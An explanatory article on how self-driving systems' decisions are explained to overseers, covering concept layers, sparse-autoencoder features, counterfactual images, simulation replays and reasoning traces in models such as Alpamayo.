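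It did so 94% of the time on held-out data from one dataset and 95% on the other. The two versions also drove almost identically in about 3,000 simulated scenes from nuPlan, a planning benchmark. For example, when starting from a standstill, the original avoided at-fault collisions in 80.3% of scenes and CW-Net in 80.7%.

The concept labels were much less accurate. Their average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.31. About 20% of the "Approaching stopped vehicle" labels were correct, as were about 10% of the "Close to another vehicle" labels. The F1 score for cyclists was effectively zero.

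Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the ranking uses only the concept scores. The scores do determine the ranking, but it is less clear that their names accurately describe what they represent. All 146 candidates belong to the same scene, so the reward layer can rank them only if their scores differ. The scores evidently carry information about the trajectories that the displayed names don't convey. The close match with the original planner, despite poor labels, also suggests this.

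### Three incidents with a safety driver

The road tests took place on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher also in the car. A screen showed the detected objects, the planned trajectory and each concept as a percentage.

In one place, the car kept stopping just before a pickup and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high probability for "Close to another vehicle", which meant within 3 metres. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles and switched the automation back on, the probability fell and the car set off.

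This fits the explanation, but moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else around it. And for this test, Kenny and colleagues used a simpler variant in which the original planner drove and the concept classifier only ran alongside it. Because the concepts played no part in the decision, the evidence comes from the driver's experiment, not from the design of the network.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the score for the concept "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone and repeated the run, the car stopped in the same place, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept scores. This rules out the cone as the cause. It is weaker evidence that a falsely detected vehicle caused the stop, because the team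 didn't change the concept score to see whether the car would then keep going.

The remaining incident involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1%, so the driver began to engage the automation at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit them. Separate rule-based safety software had stopped the car.

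A low reading from such a poor classifier would normally mean little, but Kenny and colleagues argue that the failure is informative. A concept that the classifier can't find may be missing from the planner's internal representation, and in this case it was. The incident also shows a limit of explaining only one component. The concepts described the planner, but the stop was caused by software that the display did not cover.

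### The online replication

Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the three incidents to 120 US residents in an online study. One group read CW-Net's explanation of each, and the control group read only that the car had learned from expert human drivers. Everyone then saw the driver's original, mistaken belief and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7.

Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them, a large difference of 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$, $p < 0.001$). Agreement was also lower with the explanations in each incident, by 0.83 standard deviations for the parked vehicles, 1.04 for the cone and 1.39 for the cyclist.

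In the study, the explanations made people doubt a wrong belief, but this doesn't show that they understood the car, because nobody had to name the real cause or predict what the car would do next. Kenny and colleagues avoided asking about the correct belief because the explanation more or less stated it. The participants also weren't driving, so the results don't measure how quickly or well they would have taken over.

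In a fourth, more troubling incident, which the main results leave out, the car braked for no visible reason while the stopped-vehicle concept was active. Further analysis traced the braking to a fault in the part that generates candidate trajectories. The explanation had named the wrong cause, but participants who saw it still moved away from the driver's belief by a statistically significant amount. A safety driver with only a second or two cannot remove a cone and run the test again, so could not tell a correct explanation from a wrong one.

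### Features inside the network

CW-Net can report only the concepts its developers chose. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly examined a driving model's internal numbers directly to find out which concepts it has formed by itself and what each one does.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect one fact from a model's internal activations. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues used probes on six small vision-language models, one of them fine-tuned for driving. They generated simulated street images that differed in a single respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. The probes reliably detected whether an object was present but mostly not which way it was facing, and accuracy dropped quickly with distance.

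Sometimes the probe found the fact but the model still answered a question about it wrongly. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. They call it a perceptual failure when the probe can't find the fact either. An engineer whose model overlooked a child between two parked cars could use this distinction to decide what to examine. If the failure was perceptual, the engineer would look at the vision part of the model, and if it was cognitive, at how the model connects what it has encoded with language.

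A probe needs someone to specify the fact in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It takes the network's internal vector $x$ and learns to rebuild it as

$$x \approx Dz,$$

where each column of $D$ is a feature and most entries of $z$ are zero, so only a few features are active at once. People then look at the scenes in which a feature is most active and try to give it a name.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on GTRS and iPad, two research models that score candidate trajectories. They distinguish between a feature that is active and one that contributes to the choice. In one scene, a feature for the yellow markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight. A display of active features alone would have been misleading.

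GTRS gives each trajectory separate scores for things like collisions, progress and traffic lights. Several features responded to a car ahead, and they affected the collision scores much more for trajectories that would have hit that car, as they should. But one of them also affected the traffic-light score, probably because the model had learned that a close car in front often means a queue at a junction. An engineer would want to find this shortcut, because a row of parked vehicles could trigger it with no traffic light nearby.

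Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed harmful. The overall driving score, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the 0.524 of the original model without an autoencoder. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875 and progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car had become more cautious. They chose the features for their effects on the scores and did not establish what each one represents, so the fault is not fully explained.

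The work also found problems with heatmaps. In GTRS, the structure of the image network tended to produce high scores in the middle of the image, whatever the feature. Some features may represent lighting or weather, which have no particular location to highlight. Removing iPad's rear camera did not change the model's internal features, so an overseer would have been wrong to assume that it was tracking traffic behind the car.

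Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, measured how well a feature's name predicts its effect in a planner with a single front camera. The planner receives the intended route (straight on, left or right) as an input, which makes it less impressive that groups of features matched the route with 98.3% accuracy. The camera image alone accounted for only 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for a further 18.5%.

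In their more useful experiment, Gagvani and colleagues edited the images, turning green lights red or adding stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features responded. Then they increased each of those features by hand, without changing the image, and measured the planned braking. If the features meant what they appeared to mean, increasing them should have affected braking in the same way as editing the image. The two effects agreed in direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and their correlation was 0.172. A feature that responds to a red light is thus only slightly more likely than not to make the car brake. The researchers also tested only single plans, so they could not see how a car would behave if the change persisted as it drove.

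Similar tools now exist for driving world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop as well as how to drive. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, grouped related features into blocks and compared them with scene graphs for 300 camera images. They also chose two scenes in which one model, SimWAM, planned a trajectory that led to a collision. In one scene, strengthening a pattern linked to the rear of cars made the car slow down and avoid a truck. Deleting a block linked to the road did the same in the other.

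The edits were 10.3 and 2.5 times the size of the model's original internal signal, large enough that they could alter the plan for reasons unrelated to cars or roads. Tao and colleagues also searched for the edits on the same kind of scenes they had used to fit the method, and they leave open whether the edits would work in new scenes.

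## What would have made the car act differently?

Editing a network's internal features can show an engineer what would have changed a plan, but most overseers think about what is happening on the street. A remote operator watching the stopped car is likely to ask why it is waiting instead of pulling out around the van. This is a contrastive question, which compares what the car did with an alternative the person expected. Researchers call these the fact and the foil.

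The useful answer depends on which alternative the operator has in mind. If they want to know why the car is waiting instead of pulling out, the reason may be the cyclist in the oncoming lane. If they want to know why it is waiting instead of asking for help, the cyclist hardly matters, and the reason may be that the software predicts the van will move off soon. If they ask only "why did you stop?", the software has to infer which alternative they mean.

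A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to the alternative action (the foil), such as "if the cyclist had not been there, the car would have pulled out". *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) credits Wachter and colleagues with one of the earliest uses of the idea in machine learning. They searched for the smallest change to an input that would change a model's prediction, without needing access to the model's internals. Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual can show that the colour of a traffic light mattered.

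### Editing the image

For a model $M$ that makes a decision from a camera image $x$, the search looks for a new image $x'$ that leads to the foil $y'$ and stays close to the original:

$$\min_{x'}\; L\big(M(x'), y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

The term $L$ is large while the model still makes its original decision, $d$ measures how far the image has changed, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the search can alter any pixel, it tends to find an adversarial example, a pattern too faint for people to see that still flips the decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent. They differ in whether the change means anything to a person. An overseer can't use the explanation that the car would have set off if thousands of pixels had been very slightly different, even if it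 is true.

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by searching only among images that a generator network can produce. The software labels each region of the scene, for example as road, car or building, and gives each type of region a code for its appearance. The generator rebuilds the image from the labels and the codes. Because the search changes only the codes, a traffic light can turn green but no vehicle can move. The user can also restrict the search to one type of region.

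Researchers searched for image changes that would flip the decision of a classifier that judged from a single image whether the car could move forward. In one scene, with a car stopped ahead, the unrestricted search turned the traffic light green and switched off the other car's brake lights, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary. When they restricted the search to the traffic light, turning it green was enough to flip the decision, even though the stopped car still blocked the way. Red or green gleams on the fronts of buildings could also flip it. Engineers would want to fix both faults before using such a model on the road.

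STEEX can't show whether the van's position mattered, because it can't move the van. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, removed that restriction. Their generator represents a street scene as up to 40 "blobs", which usually correspond to separate things in the scene. Blob $k$ has spatial parameters $\phi_k$ (position, size, shape and angle) and a style $\psi_k$. The distance from the original is

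$$d = \sum_k \lVert \phi_k - \phi_k^{0}\rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi_k^{0}\rVert_1,$$

where the superscript 0 marks the original values. Adding up absolute differences in this way favours changing a few things and leaving the rest alone. For the stopped car, the search might shift the van towards the kerb until the model judged that there was room to pass.

Zemni and colleagues also tested whether the images helped people understand a model. They trained a classifier to decide whether the car could turn right, and deliberately gave it a fault by letting vehicles on the left also affect its answer. Twenty people saw example decisions with counterfactual images, and another twenty saw the decisions alone. On new images, the first group predicted the model's answer correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the other group ($p = 0.0028$). When asked to describe the model, 65% of the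 first group mentioned the left side and nobody in the other group did. The scoring was crude, since it counted anyone who used the word "left", but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. About a third of the people who saw the explanations still missed the fault.

These classifiers label an image and do not plan a trajectory. Jacob and colleagues note that the generator may also slightly change regions outside the chosen one when it rebuilds the picture, so an overseer can't be certain that the visible edit alone flipped the decision.

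### Replaying the situation

A single edited image doesn't show how other road users would have reacted over the next few seconds. Simulation can. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a method called CEMA that replays a situation many times and looks for what the decision depended on. In their main example, another vehicle has cut in front of the self-driving car and begun to slow down, and the car moves to the left lane. CEMA explains the lane change in five steps:

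1. It takes a query that specifies the action and its timing. In the tests, the researchers wrote these queries by hand.
2. It rolls the recorded scene back to a moment before the action.
3. It runs the scene forward 100 times. Each replay draws a destination and path for every other vehicle from the planner's own predictions, and the planner chooses what the car does.
4. It records whether the car changed lanes in each replay, and how it scored on travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching its destination.
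5. It compares the replays that contain the lane change with those that don't.

The comparison produces two kinds of explanation. A teleological explanation, or explanation by purpose, gives the score that differs most between the two groups of replays. A mechanistic explanation gives what other vehicles did. CEMA describes their behaviour with yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates" or "slower than the car", and fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from them. Each feature's weight is its causal score. CEMA scores behaviour before the lane change separately from behaviour during and after it, because a feature could make the lane change more likely at one moment and less likely later, and the two effects could otherwise cancel out.

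A simple text generator turns the top-ranked causes into sentences. When a passenger asks why the car will change lanes, CEMA answers that this will reduce the time to the goal. If the passenger keeps asking why, it answers that the other vehicle will be slower, and then that the other vehicle will decelerate and turn right. When the passenger asks what would have happened if the other vehicle had not changed lanes earlier, CEMA answers that the car would have gone straight. In another version, the passenger asks why the car isn't going straight. This question names the foil, going straight, and CEMA answers that it would take longer.

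### A worked example

Suppose the 100 replays come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Lead vehicle | Replays | Car changes lane | Car stays in lane | Share changing lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Does not slow down | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% |

CEMA builds on a psychological model by Quillien and Lucas, in which people judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across imagined alternatives. Here the correlation is

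$$\frac{54 \cdot 32 - 6 \cdot 8}{\sqrt{60 \cdot 40 \cdot 62 \cdot 38}} \approx 0.71.$$

A logistic regression on this feature alone would give it a weight of $\ln\frac{54/6}{8/32} = \ln 36 \approx 3.6$. If a vehicle further back accelerated in 50 of the replays, and the car changed lanes in 31 of those and in 31 of the other 50, that vehicle would score zero on both measures. The software would report the slowing lead vehicle and omit the other.

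The correlation also depends on how often the simulator makes the lead vehicle slow down. If the lead vehicle slowed in only 10 replays, and the car still changed lanes in 90% of those and 20% of the rest, the correlation would fall to 0.47 even though the car behaved the same way. The regression weight would stay at 3.6, which is a good reason to prefer it to the correlation.

The comparison behind explanations by purpose can mislead more easily. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on randomised trials, but the planner chooses when to change lanes, mostly when the road ahead is slow. Suppose that changing lanes cuts the trip from 30 seconds to 22 if the lead vehicle slows, and that the trip takes 20 seconds either way if it doesn't. With the counts in the table, the trip averages 21.7 seconds with the lane change and 21.6 without, which hides the saving. For these explanations, CEMA reduces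 this risk by rolling back only to the moment before the lane change, when the lead vehicle has already begun to slow.

### How well the replays explain

In four simulated scenarios, CEMA picked out causes that agreed with expert explanations. It still did so after the researchers expanded the lane-change scenario to 20 vehicles, which gave 180 features, most of them irrelevant. It also found the right causes with far fewer than 100 replays. However, four scenarios is a small sample, and the experts were the planner's developers, two of whom also worked on CEMA.

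In a survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best ones other people had written after watching animations of the same scenes. They rated the human explanations 0.16 points lower on a 5-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. When nothing identified which explanations were CEMA's, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant. The raters could not check which explanations accurately described the planner, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

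*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a follow-up that replaces the fixed statistics with a language model that queries the simulator. The model can remove a vehicle, add one or make one behave differently, and then read the result, for up to ten rounds before it writes an explanation. For one lane change, the language model DeepSeek-R1 reported that the car stayed in its lane both when the other vehicle's manoeuvre was prevented and when that vehicle was removed.

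Across ten scenarios, AXIS raised the correctness scores of all five language models tested by 0.23 to 0.64 points out of 5. These gains probably overstate its benefit, because another language model graded the explanations and the researchers used those grades to choose the best explanation from all the rounds, while the baseline had one attempt. The explanations were also meant to help the grader predict a vehicle's next action, but the grader's accuracy rose for two of the models and fell for three.

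Some driving models now answer counterfactual questions without a replay. In an example from *DriveFoundry* (2026), the model plans to change lanes and yield. When asked whether it would decide differently if the navigation command were to go straight, it answers that it would keep its lane and yield. This answer is a prediction, which an engineer can check by changing the navigation command and running the planner again.

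### Do people prefer a purpose or a mechanism?

CEMA can explain a lane change by its purpose or by what the other vehicle did. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines which kind of explanation people prefer. In the study, 54 people watched short animations from a set of 14 driving scenarios and described what a car did in each. They then explained why it did that rather than something else to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated the 986 explanations from these last three prompts.

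Explanations by purpose and mechanistic explanations were rated slightly higher in quality than counterfactual ones, by 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. Raters also judged how far each explanation referred to the car's goals or intentions, and this was the best predictor of both quality and trust, whichever prompt the writer had answered. It made no difference whether the writers had been told that the car drove itself.

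This is weak evidence against counterfactuals. The counterfactual prompt asked writers to change the scenario, but raters judged the results as explanations of what the car had actually done. The study also measured only opinions, not whether any kind of explanation helped people predict what the car would do. OCTET's counterfactual images did help with prediction.

Explaining a car's actions by their purpose has its own risks for an overseer. "The car is waiting to let the cyclist pass" would sound satisfying even if the car had never detected the cyclist. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could also use such language after a crash to draw attention away from the people who designed the car.

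### Commentary from decision trees

Human drivers mix these kinds of explanation. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded a driving instructor who explained his decisions aloud while driving in London. In three hours of video, he usually announced what he had observed, then what he planned to do, and then made general remarks. He also used counterfactuals. For example, he explained that if he had tried to go round a bus, he would have got stuck behind another vehicle.

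The researchers then generated commentary in this style from decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of simple conditions. They trained the trees on annotated records of the drives, including the type, action and position of nearby road users. To explain a stop, the software follows the path through the tree and merges overlapping conditions, so "closer than 50 metres" and "closer than 10 metres" become "closer than 10 metres". It keeps the conditions that contributed most to the prediction and puts them into a sentence. For a counterfactual, it looks for changes to the inputs that would lead to a different action. A developer can specify inputs that it must not change.

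Human judges found the explanations of stopping and moving off more intelligible and plausible than those of lane changes. Every condition in the explanations can be inspected, but they come from a decision tree, a separate model that has learned to imitate the driving. If an end-to-end model controlled the car, the tree could predict the same stop for a different reason, and its explanation would be wrong about why the car stopped.

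### What the answer depends on

Errors in the simulator carry over into the replay. Gyevnar and colleagues made CEMA's predictions of other vehicles less and less accurate, and the causal scores barely changed. But every replay used the same list of manoeuvres, so the test couldn't show what happens if the simulator leaves out something that real drivers do. The planner in these tests also had access to the state of every vehicle. If perception had wrongly classed a van as queueing, the replay would need to reproduce that error. An end-to-end model would need realistic camera images for every replay.

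Replays can miss a cause when the van and the cyclist would each have kept the car waiting, just as removing one object at a time can. If the cyclist is present in nearly all of the replays, the car will nearly always wait, with or without the van, so the van may score close to zero. Some of the replays therefore have to leave out both.

Even with a perfect simulator, someone has to decide which changes to consider. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that reasonable requirements lead to five fundamentally different types of counterfactual, some about a single decision and others about a system's overall reasoning. The change can also be to the agent's training data. *D'BEAST* (2026) looks for the smallest group of bad experiences in a driving agent's training log such that, if the agent relearned without them, it would drop its chosen action.

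Knowing that different training data would have changed the car's decision could help an engineer who can alter the data, but not an operator with a car blocking the road. The operator needs a change they can make themselves, such as confirming that the van is parked. The smallest change that would get the car moving may be for the van to leave, but the operator can only wait for that.

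## How do driving models put their reasons into words?

CEMA, the method that replays a situation in simulation, finds the causes first and then fits them into a simple sentence. Most driving models that produce explanations in words instead generate the sentence with a neural network trained on examples of what people write about driving. These sentences are fluent and can mention anything in the scene. Whether the stated reason could have affected the car depends on when the software writes the text.

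### Before, alongside or after the plan

A separate explainer describes a decision that the driving model has already made. The driving model takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory. The explainer then takes in the images and the trajectory, sometimes with other information from inside the driving model, and writes a sentence such as "The car is waiting because the van ahead has stopped". Nothing flows back to the driving model, so switching off the explainer would not change how the car drives. Hint-AD, with its frozen driving model, is built this way.

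In a model with parallel outputs, one network turns the images into a shared internal state. One branch converts that state into a trajectory and another converts it into text, and neither branch uses the other's output. The trajectory and the text often agree because they are based on the same information. But the text could describe the car as waiting for a cyclist while the trajectory has it pull out round a van.

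A reasoning-first model writes its trace, then plans the trajectory from the trace and the images. For example, the trace "van parked, oncoming lane occupied, wait" would be part of the planner's input.

In the table, $o$ is the camera images and other inputs, $e$ is the text, and $\tau$ is the trajectory. Each $p$ is the probability of an output given what is to the right of the bar.

| Design | Order of calculation | Can the text change this trajectory? |
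|---|---|---|
| Separate explainer | $p(\tau \mid o)$, then $p(e \mid o, \tau)$ | No |
| Parallel outputs | $p(\tau \mid o)$ and $p(e \mid o)$ | No |
| Reasoning first | $p(e \mid o)$, then $p(\tau \mid o, e)$ | Possibly |

The last entry is only "possibly" because the planner still receives $o$. If it relies on the images alone, then $p(\tau \mid o, e) = p(\tau \mid o)$ and the trace doesn't affect the plan. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, calls the general risk post-hoc rationalization, meaning text that looks like reasoning although a separate planner produced the action. Text written afterwards can still be accurate if the explainer has good information about the driving model.

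### An explainer that looks where the controller looks

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a driving controller and a separate explainer. The controller took the latest four frames from a dashboard camera and predicted the car's acceleration and change of course. It divided the image into 240 regions and gave each an attention weight. The researchers then froze the controller and trained the explainer to write a description of the car's action and a reason for it, using the video and the controller's two outputs.

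In one version, the explainer reused the controller's attention map. In another it had its own map, and training penalized it for looking elsewhere:

$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right).$$

Here $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is the controller's attention to region $i$ at time $t$, $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ is the explainer's, and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the penalty. A third explainer, used for comparison, had no penalty and could attend to any region. In one scene where the car slowed, the controller's attention covered the vehicle in front, and both aligned explainers gave that vehicle as the reason. The unconstrained explainer described the car as turning right.

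The training text came from Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), a dataset built by Kim and colleagues. It contains 6,984 videos, about 77 hours of human driving, with more than 26,000 annotated actions. Annotators imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote separately what the driver did and why. Like Hint-AD's training text, these explanations are observers' guesses about another person's reasons. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can collect the real ground truth, a human account of what the controller was "thinking".

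Three judges rated the explanations for 250 stretches of video. A majority found 66.0% correct with the penalty, 64.0% without any alignment and 62.4% with the shared map. The gap between the best two is five stretches, too few to show that alignment helped. Alignment also carries any faults in the attention map over into the explanations. Concentrating the controller's attention on fewer regions tended to improve the text scores but made its acceleration predictions worse.

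### Models that drive and talk

The British company Wayve trained LINGO-1, from September 2023, on commentary that expert drivers gave as they drove, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*. Drivers know more about their own reasons than observers do, but these were still human reasons, not those of Wayve's driving model. LINGO-1 was an "open-loop" commentator, so it did not steer. White (2023) wrote in *Wayve pioneers new AI model for autonomous driving*, for Virgin, an investor in Wayve, that people could also ask LINGO-1 which factors in the scene mattered.

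LINGO-2 combined driving and commentary. A vision model turns the camera images into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The language model takes these tokens, along with the car's speed and route, and produces both a trajectory and a commentary, according to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*. Sharing a network does not guarantee that the trajectory and commentary agree. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), some of them at Wayve, warn in *SimLingo* that a driving model can answer questions about a scene in ways inconsistent with its own behaviour unless training connects the language to its actions.

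Waymo's EMMA (2024) used a large multimodal language model to understand scenes and predict trajectories. Tang and colleagues group it with models that describe the scene, the critical objects and the risks in words before producing an action or an explanation. They value this text because people can read it and compare it with traffic rules, but warn that a model may describe a scene correctly and still plan a poor trajectory.

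### The labels behind Alpamayo-R1

Alpamayo-R1, a research VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA, writes its reasoning first. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of earlier reasoning models to their training text, much of which was vague. One caption, for a person pushing a trolley towards the car, advised only caution, which could mean braking, steering or neither. Other captions gave superficial causes such as sunny weather or a wide road. Annotators often saw the whole clip, so they could cite events that happened only after the decision, such as a pedestrian who stepped out when the car was already braking.

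NVIDIA's replacement is a dataset of 700,000 video segments with what it calls Chain of Causation labels. Each label must name a decision from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for sideways movement, and it can include at most one of each. For the car behind the van, the label might be "yield" while the cyclist approaches and then "out-of-lane nudge", which NVIDIA defines as a brief, intentional crossing of the lane line to get round a blockage. The causes don't come from a fixed list, but they must have been visible in the two seconds before the decision.

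Human annotators work in two stages to keep out hindsight:

1. They watch the two seconds before the decision and record anything that could affect it, such as a stopped vehicle, a light or a lane marking. The decision point is usually half a second before the car begins to change its behaviour.
2. They watch the next six seconds, choose the decision that the car carried out and write a trace that uses only the causes from the first stage, along with any route or traffic-rule information.

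People verify only about a tenth of the data. A second annotator checks each of these labels, and experienced auditors review 10 to 20% of them. Large models such as GPT-5 write the rest of the data, using the car's recorded future path as a guide to its decision. On 2,000 samples, GPT-5 scored the structured traces 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. It may have been grading traces it had written, although its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

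The two-second limit prevents one kind of error but can cause another by excluding relevant earlier events. If the van's driver walked off ten seconds ago, the label can't include that, even though it is the best evidence that the van is parked. The labels also have the same limitation as those in BDD-X, because they explain recorded drives rather than the model's own decisions.

### A trace and its parts

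In one test scene, Alpamayo-R1 approached roadworks and wrote a trace that breaks down as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Situation | "navigating through a construction area with traffic cones" |
| Decision | "nudging to the right" |
| Cause | "to avoid construction barriers" |
| Aim | "maintain a clear path" |

An earlier version of the model described the same scene as straightforward and missed the barriers. The new trace gives an overseer a specific claim to check against the camera image. However, the trace leaves out whether the car will stay inside its lane, which is the difference between NVIDIA's two kinds of nudge. That is the most important detail for a remote operator deciding whether the car may cross a solid line to pass the van.

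### From words to waypoints

Alpamayo-R1 processes one long sequence, in which each part depends on everything before it:

$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\ o_{\text{egomotion}},\ \text{Reason},\ \tau\,].$$

The images come from cameras on the car. NVIDIA's experiments used two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, so the trace could not describe the traffic building up behind the car. A vision encoder converts each image into about 160 tokens. The "egomotion" is the car's own recent movement.

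All of this goes into the backbone, a language model called Cosmos-Reason. NVIDIA had already trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about physical situations, then added driving examples with labelled objects and reasons. The backbone writes the trace one token at a time, storing intermediate results for every image, movement and text token as it goes.

A smaller network, the action expert, reads those stored results and produces the trajectory. It doesn't write coordinates as text. It starts with random values for the car's controls and gradually turns them into a plan, a technique called flow matching that is closely related to the diffusion models behind many image generators. Each step is

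$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, \text{Reason}),$$

where $a_t$ is the current version of the controls, $v$ is the direction of change that the action expert predicts, and $\delta$ is the step size. With $\delta = 0.2$, the process takes five steps. The trace enters through $v$, so this is the point at which the words could change the path.

The finished controls are 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. A simple model of vehicle motion converts them into 64 waypoints, each with a position and a heading. They cover the next 6.4 seconds at 10 waypoints a second. NVIDIA chose controls over raw positions because noisy position data made training less stable, and because a car can physically follow a path built from acceleration and curvature.

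The whole process took 99 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell processor:

| Stage | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.43 |
| First pass through the backbone | 16.54 |
| Writing a 40-token trace | 70 |
| Producing the trajectory | 8.75 |

Without the trace, the model would need only 29 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds the trace takes. The model could write a new trace of perhaps 30 words ten times a second.

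The trace seems to be worth the time it takes. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted trajectories was on average 0.868 metres from the real one, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained without reasoning. In 75 simulated scenes, the rate of leaving the road fell from 17% to 11%. The rate of close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error. These comparisons show that training with traces helps, but the benefit could come from what the network learned during training and not from the words it writes while driving. To tell which, researchers have to change the words and check whether the path changes too.

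NVIDIA also gave the model a further round of training that rewards a match between the manoeuvre in the text and the planned path.

### Alpamayo in 2026

Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, can follow written directions such as "turn left in 200m", work with different numbers of cameras and answer users' questions, according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs Across Models, Data* (2026). NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists 8.2 billion parameters for a newer Cosmos-Reason2 backbone, 2.3 billion for the action expert and 3 million traces in the training data. By default, the model receives four frames from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds. A trace can't draw on earlier footage, so the model would have to determine from those four frames per camera whether the van is parked.

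Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, followed in August with 34 billion parameters and about 3.7 million traces (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo 2 Super*, 2026). It can draw boxes round the objects it mentions, so a reviewer can see which van an answer refers to. It can also summarize its plan as a "meta-action" such as yield, stop or change lanes.

The model's answers to questions may not explain its driving. In NVIDIA's published examples, the model plans a trajectory and answers questions in separate runs that use different cameras. The planning run includes the front telephoto camera, while the question-answering run uses a rear telephoto camera instead. If a distant cyclist is visible only through the front telephoto camera, the plan could depend on the cyclist while the answer omits them.

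These large models mostly serve as teachers for smaller ones that run in a car. On 10 November 2026, NVIDIA introduced one of these smaller models, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has a 2-billion-parameter backbone. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes it as built for real-time use on the company's in-car computer. A machine-generated summary of that post gives the time from camera image to trajectory as 160 to 190 milliseconds. NVIDIA offers the model to developers as a foundation for onboard software and presents the reasoning traces mainly as material for scoring and training. It is not yet known whether carmakers will show the traces to drivers.

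Alpamayo 2 Edge writes a reasoning trace only when it needs one, which saves computing time in routine driving. But this could leave an investigator without a trace when it matters most. If the model fails to detect a child between two parked cars, it may treat the scene as routine and write nothing.

Other developers are moving away from text altogether. Tang and colleagues describe models that learn from written reasoning but reason in internal numbers that people can't read. One, OneVL, scored 88.84 on the planning benchmark NAVSIM and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. If this pattern holds, developers will have little reason to keep the written reasoning unless overseers ask for it.

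### Summaries after an event or a trip

Suppose the car waits behind the van for four minutes and writes ten traces a second. It would produce 2,400 traces, but a remote operator who joins the call needs only one or two sentences. Software could select the traces where the decision changed, or give them all to a language model to condense. The summary might read, "Stopped behind a van and passed it when the oncoming lane cleared."

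The condensed account may be enough for the operator, but an investigator would want to know what it leaves out. The traces might have alternated between "queueing" and "parked" for three minutes before settling on "parked". They might have mentioned the cyclist only once, or stopped mentioning the van's driver after the driver walked out of view. Condensing the traces tends to remove these signs that the software was unsure.

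The Chain of Causation labels are already somewhat compressed. An eight-second sample gets at most two decisions, and the labelling model ranks the causes and keeps only those that directly influenced the decision. Annotators also prefer the immediate cause to the background one. If the car is third in a queue at a red light, the label should name the stopped car ahead, not the light. The resulting sentence is short and clear, but if the car later ran the light, an investigator would need the cause that the label left out.

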